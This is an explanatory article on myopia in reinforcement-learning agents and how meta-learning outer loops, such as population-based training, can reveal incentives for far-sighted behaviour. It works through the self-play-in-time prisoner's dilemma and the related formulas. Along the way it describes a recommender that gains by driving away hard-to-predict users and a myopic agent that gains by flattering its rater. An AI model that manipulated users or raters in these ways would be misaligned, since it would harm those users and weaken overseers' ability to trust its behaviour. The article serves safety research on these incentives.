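# Myopia in reinforcement-learning agents and how meta-learning outer loops can remove it

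## Rewards, horizons and learning in two loops

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. The program is myopic if it considers only the reward of the current step and ignores rewards that its actions bring about later. Myopia is usually considered a defect because most tasks worth automating take more than one step. Some AI safety proposals nevertheless rely on it, since a system that ignores later rewards has no incentive to manipulate people or alter its surroundings for a later payoff. Meta-learning, however, adds a second, slower optimiser that selects or adjusts the learners according to their results. Under some conditions, this produces agents that give up immediate reward for later reward, even though every update inside the learner still uses only immediate reward.

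### Rewards and the discount factor

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent interacting with its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. When the interaction divides into separate runs with a natural end, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, each run is called an episode. How one episode ends does not affect how the next begins.

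Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for recharging, and −3 if its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued.

The agent's goal is to maximise the return, a weighted sum of the rewards from the present step $t$ onwards:

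$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or take nothing now and receive 3 at the next step. Taking the small reward has a return of 1, and waiting has a return of 3γ, so waiting is better when γ is above 1/3. For example, the return from waiting is 2.7 when γ = 0.9 but only 0.6 when γ = 0.2. When γ = 0, no later reward, however large, can outweigh the 1.

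A discount factor also implies a rough horizon. Murphy (2024), in an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, reads γ as the assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then expects about a hundred more steps, and one with γ = 0.5 about two. At γ = 0 the horizon is the present step, and both textbooks call such an agent myopic. The can-collecting robot with γ = 0 never recharges, even when its battery is low, because recharging brings no immediate reward and waiting occasionally brings in a can. Myopia is harmless only where actions don't affect what comes after. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can then maximise the whole return by maximising each reward separately.

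An agent's effective horizon is how far ahead rewards still influence what it learns to do. For a single learner, the discount factor γ largely determines this horizon. When an outer loop is added, the effective horizon can differ from the one γ implies.

### Two base learners

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, belongs to the policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters directly. After a run of experience it makes the update

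$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters (in a neural network, its weights), and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. A small change of θ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes that action more likely. REINFORCE moves θ along this gradient in proportion to the return that followed, scaled by the learning rate α, so actions with high returns become more frequent.

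The choice between 1 now and 3 a step later shows what γ does to this update. Let the policy have a single parameter, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ the probability of taking the small reward. Averaged over the two possible actions, the change in θ is

$$\alpha\, p(1-p)\,(G_{\text{take}} - G_{\text{wait}}).$$

At γ = 0 the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1, so θ keeps rising and the agent learns to take the small reward nearly every time. With the same algorithm at γ = 0.9, the bracket is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, so θ falls and the agent learns to wait.

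Murphy's derivation multiplies each term of the sum above by an extra factor $\gamma^t$, with $t$ counted from the start of the episode. At γ = 0, this factor makes every term after the first zero, so the agent would learn only from the first step of each episode. The formula above, which *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also gives, omits this factor and discounts only inside the return. At γ = 0, the return becomes $G_t = r_t$, so the agent learns from every step but uses only that step's own reward.

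Q-learning works differently. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and derives its behaviour from the estimates. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size η determines how much of this difference the update removes. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives.

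Q-learning passes information about a distant reward backwards through the table one state at a time. Murphy traces this in a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. The agent learns in the first episode that the last move is worth 1, in the second that the move before it is worth 0.9, and in the third that the opening move is worth 0.81. With γ = 0, no value passes back to earlier moves, and Q(s, a) estimates the average immediate reward that has followed action a in state s. Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the right values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the step size shrinks properly. The proof assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the agent cannot observe some of that past, the average immediate reward for each action depends on the circumstances in which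 the agent happened to try it.

### Inner and outer loops

Both algorithms require choices, such as the learning rate. A researcher who trains the same model with ten learning rates and keeps the best run is already optimising the learner from outside. Meta-learning automates this. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines meta-reinforcement learning as learning part or all of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The inner loop is the base learner, which turns experience into a policy. The outer loop runs the inner loop, measures how well the resulting policies do, and uses the results to change the inner loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the number of inner-loop steps between two outer-loop steps the interval, T. With T = 100, the outer loop updates once every hundred inner-loop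 updates.

Outer loops differ in what they can change. Many change only hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and so affect the policy only through the base learner's updates. Others replace all or part of the learning rule with one that the outer loop has found. An outer loop can also change the policy's parameters directly, for instance by replacing one learner's parameters with another's. Copying parameters in this way matters a great deal for myopia because it can spread a policy through a group of learners even if no base learner's update would ever have moved towards it.

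The two loops also differ in what they measure. In the usual set-up that Beck and colleagues describe, the outer loop adds up the returns of several episodes, sometimes leaving out the earliest so that the learner can explore freely. A loss in one episode can then be worthwhile if it leads to a larger gain in a later one. The outer loop need not use the inner loop's discount factor, or even score the same quantity.

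### Population-based training

The early experiments on myopia most often use population-based training (PBT) as the outer loop. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind developed PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune settings during a single training run, instead of restarting to try each new value.

Ten learners might start with different random parameters and different learning rates. They train in parallel for T steps. The outer loop then scores each learner on its recent performance and replaces the worst 20%, here two learners, with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both the parameters and the settings. The outer loop then changes the copied settings at random, so that a learning rate of 0.1 might become 0.12 or 0.08, but leaves the parameters unchanged. Training resumes for another T steps, and the cycle repeats until the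 end of the run.

In PBT, Jaderberg and colleagues let each learner go through the procedure when it is ready, without waiting for the others, and perturb only the settings of a learner that has just received a copy. In the version Krueger and colleagues describe, every learner's settings change at each outer step. The original reinforcement-learning experiments used populations of 10 to 80, scored each learner by its last ten episodes, and left between one and ten million steps of experience between interventions. On a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks, PBT raised the average score of the best agents from 93% to 106% of human performance. Copying good parameters helped somewhat by itself, but copying and tuning together worked best.

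Jaderberg and colleagues designed PBT for cases in which the measure people care about differs from the one the learner can optimise. They write that the two should correlate but need not be the same. Their toy example has two numbers, both starting at 0.9, and a score that is highest when both are zero. One learner's objective rewards shrinking only the first number, and the other's rewards shrinking only the second. On its own, each learner drives its number to zero, ignores the other number, and stops at a score of about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. When the weaker learner copies the stronger every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the gain comes from the copying. The result is described by the outer loop's score rather than by either learner's objective. The worry about myopia is that the same thing could happen when the learners'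 objectives cover only reward at the current step and the outer loop's score covers reward over many steps.

Later papers keep PBT's basic structure but change its details. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) treats PBT as continuous training interrupted by jumps, and replaces the 20% cut-off with random selection in which fitter learners are more likely to be copied. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies PBT to eight language models trained with reinforcement learning, and lets the outer loop change the training objective as well as the learning rate. One run ended with six models on one objective and two on another. PBT can therefore change both a model's parameters and its learning rule, and developers have begun to apply it to the kind of system that safety proposals are about.

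### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Testing whether an agent gives up present reward for later reward requires a task in which the two conflict. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in game theory, provides this conflict. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Krueger and colleagues use the following rewards for one player, and the other player's rewards mirror them.

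| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Defecting gives you 1/2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. You get 1/2 instead of 0 if they cooperate (left column), and −1/2 instead of −1 if they defect (right column). If both players defect for this reason, each gets −1/2, although each would have got 0 if both had cooperated. The other player's cooperation raises your reward by 1, and your own lowers it by 1/2.

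If the players meet only once, there is no later reward to discount, so the discount factor has no effect and a far-sighted player defects just as a myopic one does. The game becomes a test of myopia when present choices affect later rounds, as in the version by Krueger and colleagues, where the agent plays against its own previous action.

### Where the question arose

Krueger and colleagues began this work in the spring of 2018, when Krueger and Leike were at DeepMind, a few months after the company published the PBT paper. Valentin Dalibard, a co-inventor of PBT, helped them with the method. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented the idea at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. Their paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, argued that meta-learning during online training can create a hidden incentive for a learner to change the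 data it will encounter. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published a fuller paper in September 2020.

Krueger and colleagues' motivating case was news recommendation. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions, or if its users become more predictable because their interests narrow or the hard-to-predict ones leave. They call the second kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a change can improve only future scores, so a myopic learner has no incentive to cause it, and making the learner myopic looks like a dependable safeguard.

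The paper disputes the word "dependable", arguing that a performance metric specifies only the ends and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means a system uses to reach them. A team that adds population-based training (PBT) to speed up training leaves the metric unchanged, but may not realize that it has changed the means the system will learn to use.

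## What it means for a learner to be myopic

Writers on AI safety use "myopia" for at least four different properties, and an outer loop can remove some of them while leaving others in place. For example, adding population-based training to a base learner with a discount factor of zero leaves the discount factor unchanged, but the trained agents may now give up immediate reward for later reward. The system would then still be myopic in its discount factor but not in its behavior.

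### Four properties with one name

A myopic learner is a learning algorithm whose updates use only the immediate reward, so its discount factor γ is 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls such training myopic optimisation. Anyone with access to the training code can check whether a learner is myopic.

A myopic agent is a trained policy that does not give up present reward for later reward. Researchers can't tell from the training code alone whether an agent is myopic, so they have to test what it does when present and later reward conflict.

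An agent is episodically myopic if it gives no weight to what happens after the current training episode. It can still plan as far ahead as the end of the episode.

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous janus (2023) describes a different restriction, consequence-blindness, in which a model's choices do not depend on any of their effects on the future, near or distant. The standard example is a model that learns to predict text from a fixed archive, where its predictions cannot change the next word because that word is already recorded.

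A system with any of these properties may still reason about the future. In an example from janus, a model that predicts the next move in a recorded chess game does better if it works out how the opponent is likely to reply.

Four systems are enough to separate every pair of properties:

| System | Myopic learner | Myopic agent | Episodic myopia | Consequence-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with γ = 0.2, choosing between 1 now and 3 at the next step | no | yes | yes | no |
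| Chess program whose only reward is winning the current game | no | no | yes | no |
| Learner with γ = 0 whose reward is a rater's approval of each answer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Language model that learns to predict existing documents | no | no | yes | yes |

With γ = 0.2, the agent takes the immediate reward of 1, even though the learner's updates also account for later rewards. If the later reward were 6, the same learner would produce an agent that waits. Whether a policy is myopic can therefore depend on the environment, whereas γ = 0 is a setting of the learner that stays the same across environments.

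The chess program will give up its queen to win twenty moves later, but it gains nothing by losing this game to get an easier opponent in the next.

The learner trained on a rater's approval is myopic but not consequence-blind. Farquhar and colleagues analyse this kind of learner with a causal influence diagram, a graph showing which quantities affect which. They say an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if setting it directly would help the agent achieve its objective. They prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. The myopic agent can still gain by flattering the rater, because flattery raises approval within the same step.

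Language models are the reverse case. A transformer, the network design behind most of them, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and later positions can use the computation done at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts early computation to help with later predictions as well as the next one. janus concludes that a model will trade some accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on. For instance, models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appears, even when the next word is almost certainly "is". Caspar Oesterheld, replying to David Krueger under the post, attributed this to limited capacity, since the same intermediate computations serve several predictions and the model has to prioritize some over others. But training never rewards the model for predicting a word that would make the rest of the document easier to predict, because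 the rest is already written. This is only partly true once the training data includes text that language models wrote.

janus describes an informal experiment that blocked the route from later predictions to earlier computation in four transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest performed only very slightly worse than an ordinary transformer, and the gap grew with size. janus offers this only as weak evidence, but it fits the view that ordinary transformers perform well partly because they are not myopic.

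### When a myopic learner produces far-sighted behaviour

The can-collecting robot with γ = 0 never recharges. Suppose that at low charge its best alternative to recharging brings in 0.2 cans per step on average, and that an overseer who understands batteries adds an approval reward of 1 whenever it recharges. The same myopic learner now produces a robot that recharges. Farquhar and colleagues propose combining a myopic learner with an overseer who supplies the foresight it lacks. Whether the resulting robot is a myopic agent depends on what counts as reward. It gives up present reward for later reward if only cans count, but gives up nothing if approval counts too.

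An agent can also decline present reward even though it values only the present. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) illustrates this with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent with a discount factor of zero should press it, but it might reason that its predecessor was a near-copy of itself and so made the same decision. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. An agent that reasons this way refrains, although its choice cannot affect what the predecessor did. The post therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and says that nobody has a precise account of the second. Defining a myopic agent by its behaviour does not require such an account, but it classifies this agent as non-myopic although the agent cares only about the present.

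Goals can extend beyond the training horizon too. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that gets reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If the two goals lead to the same behaviour during the ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so training neither favours the longer goal nor corrects it.

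### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues describe what an outer loop changes by distinguishing whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

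In the news example, the incentive to drive away hard-to-predict users is present but hidden from a myopic recommender. An outer loop that scores the recommender over a longer period may reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard, or because improving the predictions raises its score more.

Researchers often hide incentives from models. For example, they keep test data out of training because a model could otherwise score better by memorising the answers. Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding a behaviour, since the behaviour can still occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage in some cases. A recommender with an incentive to keep its users' opinions fixed, rather than just no incentive to change them, might work against a reader who is changing their mind because of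 a good argument.

The theorem in *MONA* uses "incentive" more narrowly. It defines incentives by the agent's own objective, so an agent with γ = 0 has no incentive to influence later rewards. Krueger and colleagues would say the incentive is present in the environment but hidden from the learner. Their terms suit the question about outer loops better, because an outer loop can reveal an incentive without any change to the environment or the rewards.

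It is hard to tell from an experiment why a learner doesn't pursue an incentive. The incentive may be hidden from the learner, or the learner may just be too small, badly tuned or short of experience. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should also pursue it.

### The self-play-in-time game

Their test for reinforcement learners turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game that an agent plays against its own previous action. At every step the agent cooperates or defects. The state is whatever it did at the step before, and a coin toss sets the state for the first step. With $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, C for cooperate, and $I(\cdot)$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, the reward is

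$$r_t = I(a_{t-1} = C) + \beta\, I(a_t = C) - \tfrac12, \qquad \beta = -\tfrac12.$$

This gives four possible rewards:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated at the previous step** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Defected at the previous step** | −1 | −1/2 |

The rewards are the same as in the one-shot dilemma, with the agent's earlier self in place of the other player. Compared with cooperating, defecting always adds 1/2 to the reward at the current step and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2, so there is an incentive to cooperate.

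How much an agent must care about the future to act on it follows from the return. Write $c_t = 1$ if the agent cooperates at step $t$ and 0 if it defects. In a game with no last step and γ below 1, collecting the terms that belong to each action gives

$$G_t = c_{t-1} - \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} + (\gamma + \beta)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_{t+k}.$$

The agent cannot affect the first two terms. Each later act of cooperation contributes γ + β, discounted to the present, whatever the agent does at other steps. With β = −1/2, that contribution is positive only when γ > 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains 0.4 from each act of cooperation, valued at the moment it acts, so it should always cooperate, while an agent with γ = 0.2 loses 0.3 and should always defect. When γ is exactly 1/2, the choice makes no difference.

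In the experiments, the agent does not observe the state, so its policy is a single probability of cooperating. Letting it see its previous action would not change the best policy, because cooperating has the same drawbacks and benefits after either action.

Because of the threshold, we expect an agent to defect at γ = 0.4 as well as at γ = 0, so defection alone cannot distinguish the two. Cooperation is more informative, because a cooperating agent gives up reward that a purely present-minded policy would take. Since the threshold is γ > −β, moving β closer to zero makes the test more sensitive. With β = −0.1, for example, any γ above 0.1 favours cooperation.

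Krueger and colleagues also ran versions with β = 0 and β = 1/2 to help interpret the main result. With β = 0, cooperating doesn't affect immediate reward but still brings 1 later. A myopic learner is indifferent, so a consistent drift towards cooperation would suggest that later reward influences the learner when immediate reward doesn't oppose it. With β = 1/2, cooperating increases reward both now and later, so even a perfectly myopic learner should cooperate. If it didn't, the problem would be its optimisation, such as a poor learning rate or too much noise, rather than its horizon. Comparing the three settings helps separate a systematic bias towards later reward from unreliable behaviour.

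### Why REINFORCE with γ = 0 defects

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent cooperates. By the time it acts, its previous action is fixed, and the expected reward for the current step is

$$I(a_{t-1} = C) - \tfrac12\, p - \tfrac12.$$

The slope of this expression in $p$ is −1/2. REINFORCE with γ = 0 follows that slope, so it moves towards defection. Cooperating would raise the next reward by 1, but that reward never enters the update. The log-odds of cooperating, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change by $-\tfrac12 \alpha\, p(1-p)$ per step on average.

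Carlsmith raises a doubt about this kind of argument, using a similar game in which an agent each day either takes 1 for itself (defecting) or gives 10 to the next day's agent (cooperating). As he understands it, simple policy-gradient methods learn to defect. But he wonders in a footnote whether the high reward an agent gets today because it cooperated yesterday might reinforce cooperation, since an agent with a cooperative policy is likely to be cooperating again when that reward arrives.

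In the self-play-in-time game, REINFORCE cancels this effect exactly. If the agent cooperates with probability $p = 0.8$, it cooperates four times as often as it defects, so the extra reward from yesterday's cooperation arrives four times as often when it cooperates. But REINFORCE moves the log-odds in proportion to $1 - p = 0.2$ when the agent cooperates and to $p = 0.8$ when it defects, which makes each push towards defection four times as large. On average the pushes from the extra reward balance, and only the −1/2 remains. Many policy-gradient methods subtract an expected reward from the actual one, which preserves the balance as long as the expectation doesn't depend on the current action. The cancellation depends on the update rule, so γ = 0 alone doesn't guarantee it. Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes settles into cooperation without any outer loop.

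Krueger and colleagues tested REINFORCE with γ = 0 and no outer loop as their baseline. They drew the policy's starting parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so most learners began with a probability of cooperating between about 27% and 73%. The learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1. A learner failed the test, revealing the incentive to cooperate, if it cooperated more often than it defected. The baseline learners almost never failed.

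The learning rate α affects how quickly this happens. Under the average update, a learner that starts at $p = 0.5$ takes about 27/α steps to fall to 10% cooperation, or roughly 270 steps at α = 0.1 and 2,700 at α = 0.01. A slow learner may therefore still cooperate fairly often early in a run, even though every average update moves it towards defection.

A second unit test in the paper has no rewards or discount factor. A model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step, so the model can predict it perfectly. Predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected error now but reduces the error at the next step. This lowers the total error over two steps if the variance removed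 is greater than the error added. The baseline model, trained by ordinary gradient descent, also passed this test by continuing to make the best immediate prediction.

### Discount factors and episode boundaries

One might object that a discount factor acts only within an episode, so episode boundaries, not γ, keep an agent's concerns short. This point came up in the discussion under Wei Dai's 2019 post on question-answering systems, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Wei Dai expected gradient descent to make a far-sighted model steadily more short-sighted, since caring about later episodes reduces reward in the current one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the discount factor applies between steps within an episode, but not between episodes. An agent that has learned to weigh rewards many steps ahead might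 continue to do so past the boundary, especially if one episode runs into the next in the real world. Wei Dai then asked why one would not set the per-step discount factor to zero as well.

The exchange shows that these two safeguards have different gaps. A learner with γ = 0.99 and a hard boundary still trains an agent to plan, and relies on the planning to stop at a boundary the agent may not recognise. With γ = 0, training never credits an action with later reward, whether or not that reward falls across a boundary. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger expects episodic myopia to be considerably harder to verify in a trained model than per-step myopia, because an inspector has to find out how far the model's optimisation reaches, rather than only whether it optimises over several steps at all.

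Neither safeguard changes the environment. Resetting a chessboard between games does, and it removes the incentive to prepare for later games. If the boundary between episodes exists only in the developer's bookkeeping, the incentive is still there but hidden. For example, a developer could call each step of the self-play-in-time game an episode, but each action would still set the starting state of the next episode.

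Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode that developers may confuse. The intuitive episode is whatever unit they call an episode, such as a day, a game or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises a model for failing to optimise. For REINFORCE with γ = 0 in the test game, this is a single step. Carlsmith warns that the intuitive episode is often easy to identify but gives little information about the incentivized episode, which developers have to work out from the details of the training process.

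Even an update that uses only the current reward can favour later reward. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged after a successful episode and randomises all its parameters after a failed one. In the test game, this algorithm ends in permanent cooperation if each step is an episode, a reward of at least 0 counts as success, and every policy either always cooperates or always defects. A defector soon gets −1/2 for defecting after its own previous defection, and the algorithm randomises it. A cooperator whose previous action was also cooperation gets 0 at every step, so the algorithm never changes it.

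Ofer later agreed that the argument does not carry over to gradient descent, though it may apply to evolutionary algorithms. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested asking of any algorithm whether it makes a policy with a given property more likely to emerge. Ofer's algorithm favors policies that bring high rewards in later episodes, because only such policies last. REINFORCE with γ = 0 does not favor them in the test game, because the average update always lowers the probability of cooperating.

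## How an outer loop that sums rewards lengthens the horizon

In the self-play-in-time game, REINFORCE with γ = 0 learns to defect because its update leaves out the reward that cooperation brings at the next step. An outer loop can include that reward by summing all the agent's rewards over T steps. Its score then counts both the 1/2 that the agent loses by cooperating and the 1 that it gains a step later.

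The claim that this makes the agent far-sighted rests on four premises:

1. The outer loop scores the agent on the sum of its rewards over T steps.
2. The later effects of the agent's early actions arrive within those T steps.
3. The outer loop can change whatever produces the actions, such as the policy's parameters.
4. The outer loop moves the policy further towards later reward than the inner loop moves it back.

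If all four conditions hold, the agent comes to give up present reward for later reward, even though the inner loop's discount factor stays at zero. Any of the conditions can fail, and the game is simple enough that we can calculate when they do.

### What a summed score favours

Let q be the probability that the agent cooperates, which is the same at every step. Over T steps, the agent cooperates qT times on average and loses 1/2 each time. Each act of cooperation also adds 1 at the following step, except for the last of the T actions, whose benefit arrives after the outer loop has stopped counting. The benefits therefore add up to q(T − 1). With a coin toss for the starting state, the expected sum is

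$$J_T(q) = \frac12 - \frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{T}{2} - 1\right) q.$$

Krueger and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their reward function. The slope T/2 − 1 is the amount by which the expected sum rises as q goes from 0 to 1:

| Interval T | Slope in q | Policy with the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/2 | always defect |
| 2 | 0 | any |
| 10 | 4 | always cooperate |
| 100 | 49 | always cooperate |

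At T = 1 the outer loop has the same target as the myopic inner loop. At T = 2 the agent gives up reward for two acts of cooperation and gets the benefit of one, so it breaks even. Over ten steps, an agent that always cooperates gets an average total reward of −0.5, entirely because it may start in a bad state, while one that always defects gets −4.5.

Over a very long window, the average reward per step approaches (q − 1)/2, which is minus half the probability of defecting. This is linear in q, because the squared terms from multiplying the probabilities of two consecutive actions cancel. A mixed policy is therefore never better than both extremes.

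For other values of β, the effect of cooperating on the current reward, the slope is (1 + β)T − 1. As long as β is above −1, the slope is positive when

$$T > \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

With β = −0.1, where the agent gives up 0.1 now for 1 later, two steps are enough. With β = −0.9, the window must be longer than ten steps. At β = −1, the later gain only equals the sacrifice, so no window is long enough.

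The condition on T closely resembles the earlier result that a single learner cooperates when γ > −β. The outer loop's sum includes the next-step benefit of T − 1 actions out of T, so on average it gives the next reward a weight of 1 − 1/T. Substituting this weight for γ in the earlier result gives the condition on T. A window of 10 steps thus acts like a discount factor of 0.9, and a window of 100 steps like 0.99.

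All of this depends on the agent being unable to observe its position in the window. An agent that could observe it would do best to cooperate until the last step and then defect, so even a two-step window would favour cooperating at the first step.

Summing rewards is only one way for an outer loop to favour later reward. Carlsmith describes a toy version of population-based training (PBT) in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary training along the way, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the final game. Earlier games don't count towards that score, so the selection doesn't penalise an agent for losing one of them to do better in the last. Krueger and colleagues also scored their PBT populations on the reward of a single step, the last in each interval, and still found cooperation, even at T = 1, where a sum over several steps can't explain the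 result.

### When the benefit arrives too late

In the test game, the benefit of cooperating arrives after one step, so almost any window includes it. If the benefit instead arrives after d steps, the benefits of the last d actions fall outside the window, and the slope becomes T/2 − d as long as T is at least d. The outer loop then favours cooperation only if T > 2d. For example, if the benefit takes 50 steps to arrive, a window of 100 steps gives a slope of zero, even though it includes half of the benefits.

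Outer loops often have windows that are short compared with the effects that matter. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied outer loops that tune a neural network's learning rate. Such an outer loop has to run the inner training thousands of times, so researchers keep each run far shorter than a normal training run. Wu and colleagues compared the best learning-rate schedules for short and long horizons on a simple noisy cost function, then ran experiments on standard neural-network benchmarks, including image datasets. With a window of 100 steps, which they call typical of work in the area, the outer loop chose learning rates that looked good after 100 steps but were several orders of magnitude too small for the full run.

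This limits the argument about outer loops without refuting it. Wu and colleagues measured training loss, and their experiments did not involve an agent acting on its surroundings. But their outer loop was short-sighted for the same reason as the test game's outer loop at T = 1, because the gains arrived after the window it measured. An outer loop replaces the inner loop's horizon with its own, so a window of 100 steps can train an agent to give up reward now for more reward within a few dozen steps, but it gives the agent no incentive to do so when the larger reward comes after the window ends.

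Developers can also deliberately prevent a learner from receiving the benefit of its own cooperation within the window. Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to a copy within one window, so its own cooperation only lowers its sum, with slope −T/2, and a longer window makes the outer loop favour defection more strongly. This assumes that the copies do not affect one another.

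### What the outer loop can change

An outer loop may score agents on long-term reward and still fail to produce a far-sighted agent. Suppose it can change only the learning rate of REINFORCE with γ = 0. Every positive learning rate moves the agent towards defection on average, so the outer loop can choose only how fast that happens. Starting from q = 0.5, the average update lowers cooperation to about 0.2% after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1, and to about 25% at a rate of 0.01. The outer loop selects the slower learner because its summed reward is higher, but that agent is still moving towards defection.

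PBT can select a cooperative policy directly because it copies parameters as well as settings. Krueger and colleagues point out that it also intervenes many times during a single training run. Bayesian optimisation, a common method for choosing settings, typically fixes them for a whole run.

The number of interventions matters because the inner loop can undo each one. Some meta-learning researchers assume that the inner loop adapts fully to whatever the outer loop chooses. In the test game, a fully adapted learner with γ = 0 always defects, whatever its learning rate or starting parameters, so the outer loop has no differences in behavior to select on. Krueger and colleagues say that their inner loop never fully adapts because the outer loop is too powerful. Whether an outer loop removes myopia therefore depends on how much the inner loop can change the policy between two outer steps. Outer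 loops that set the discount factor avoid this conflict because they change what the inner loop learns.

### The contest between the loops

The inner loop's expected reward at each step has a slope of −1/2 in q, so over one interval its pushes towards defection add up to T/2. The outer loop pushes once, with strength T/2 − 1, in the other direction. If both loops use REINFORCE, with learning rates $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{out}}$, the log-odds of cooperating change over one interval by an average of

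$$q(1-q)\left[\alpha_{\text{out}}\left(\frac{T}{2}-1\right) - \alpha_{\text{in}}\,\frac{T}{2}\right].$$

Cooperation grows when the bracket is positive, that is, when T is above 2 and

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{out}}}{\alpha_{\text{in}}} > \frac{T}{T-2}.$$

To offset the inner loop, the outer learning rate has to be 3 times the inner one at T = 3, 1.25 times at T = 10, and 1.02 times at T = 100. With equal learning rates, the inner loop has the stronger effect at every T, but its advantage shrinks as T grows. This calculation ignores noise and treats q as fixed during the interval.

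The same expression gives the discount factor that the two loops imply together. A single learner that gave the next reward this weight would move in the same direction:

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{out}}}{\alpha_{\text{in}}+\alpha_{\text{out}}}\left(1-\frac1T\right).$$

With equal learning rates and T = 100, this is 0.495, just below the threshold of 1/2 at which cooperation becomes worthwhile. If the outer learning rate is three times the inner one, it is about 0.74, and the agent should learn to cooperate even though the base learner still has γ = 0.

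These numbers change a great deal if the outer loop averages the T rewards instead of summing them. Each outer update shrinks by a factor of T, while the inner loop still makes T updates per interval. The outer learning rate then has to be 12.5 times the inner one at T = 10, and 102 times at T = 100. A developer might assume the choice between a sum and an average doesn't matter, since both rank policies in the same order.

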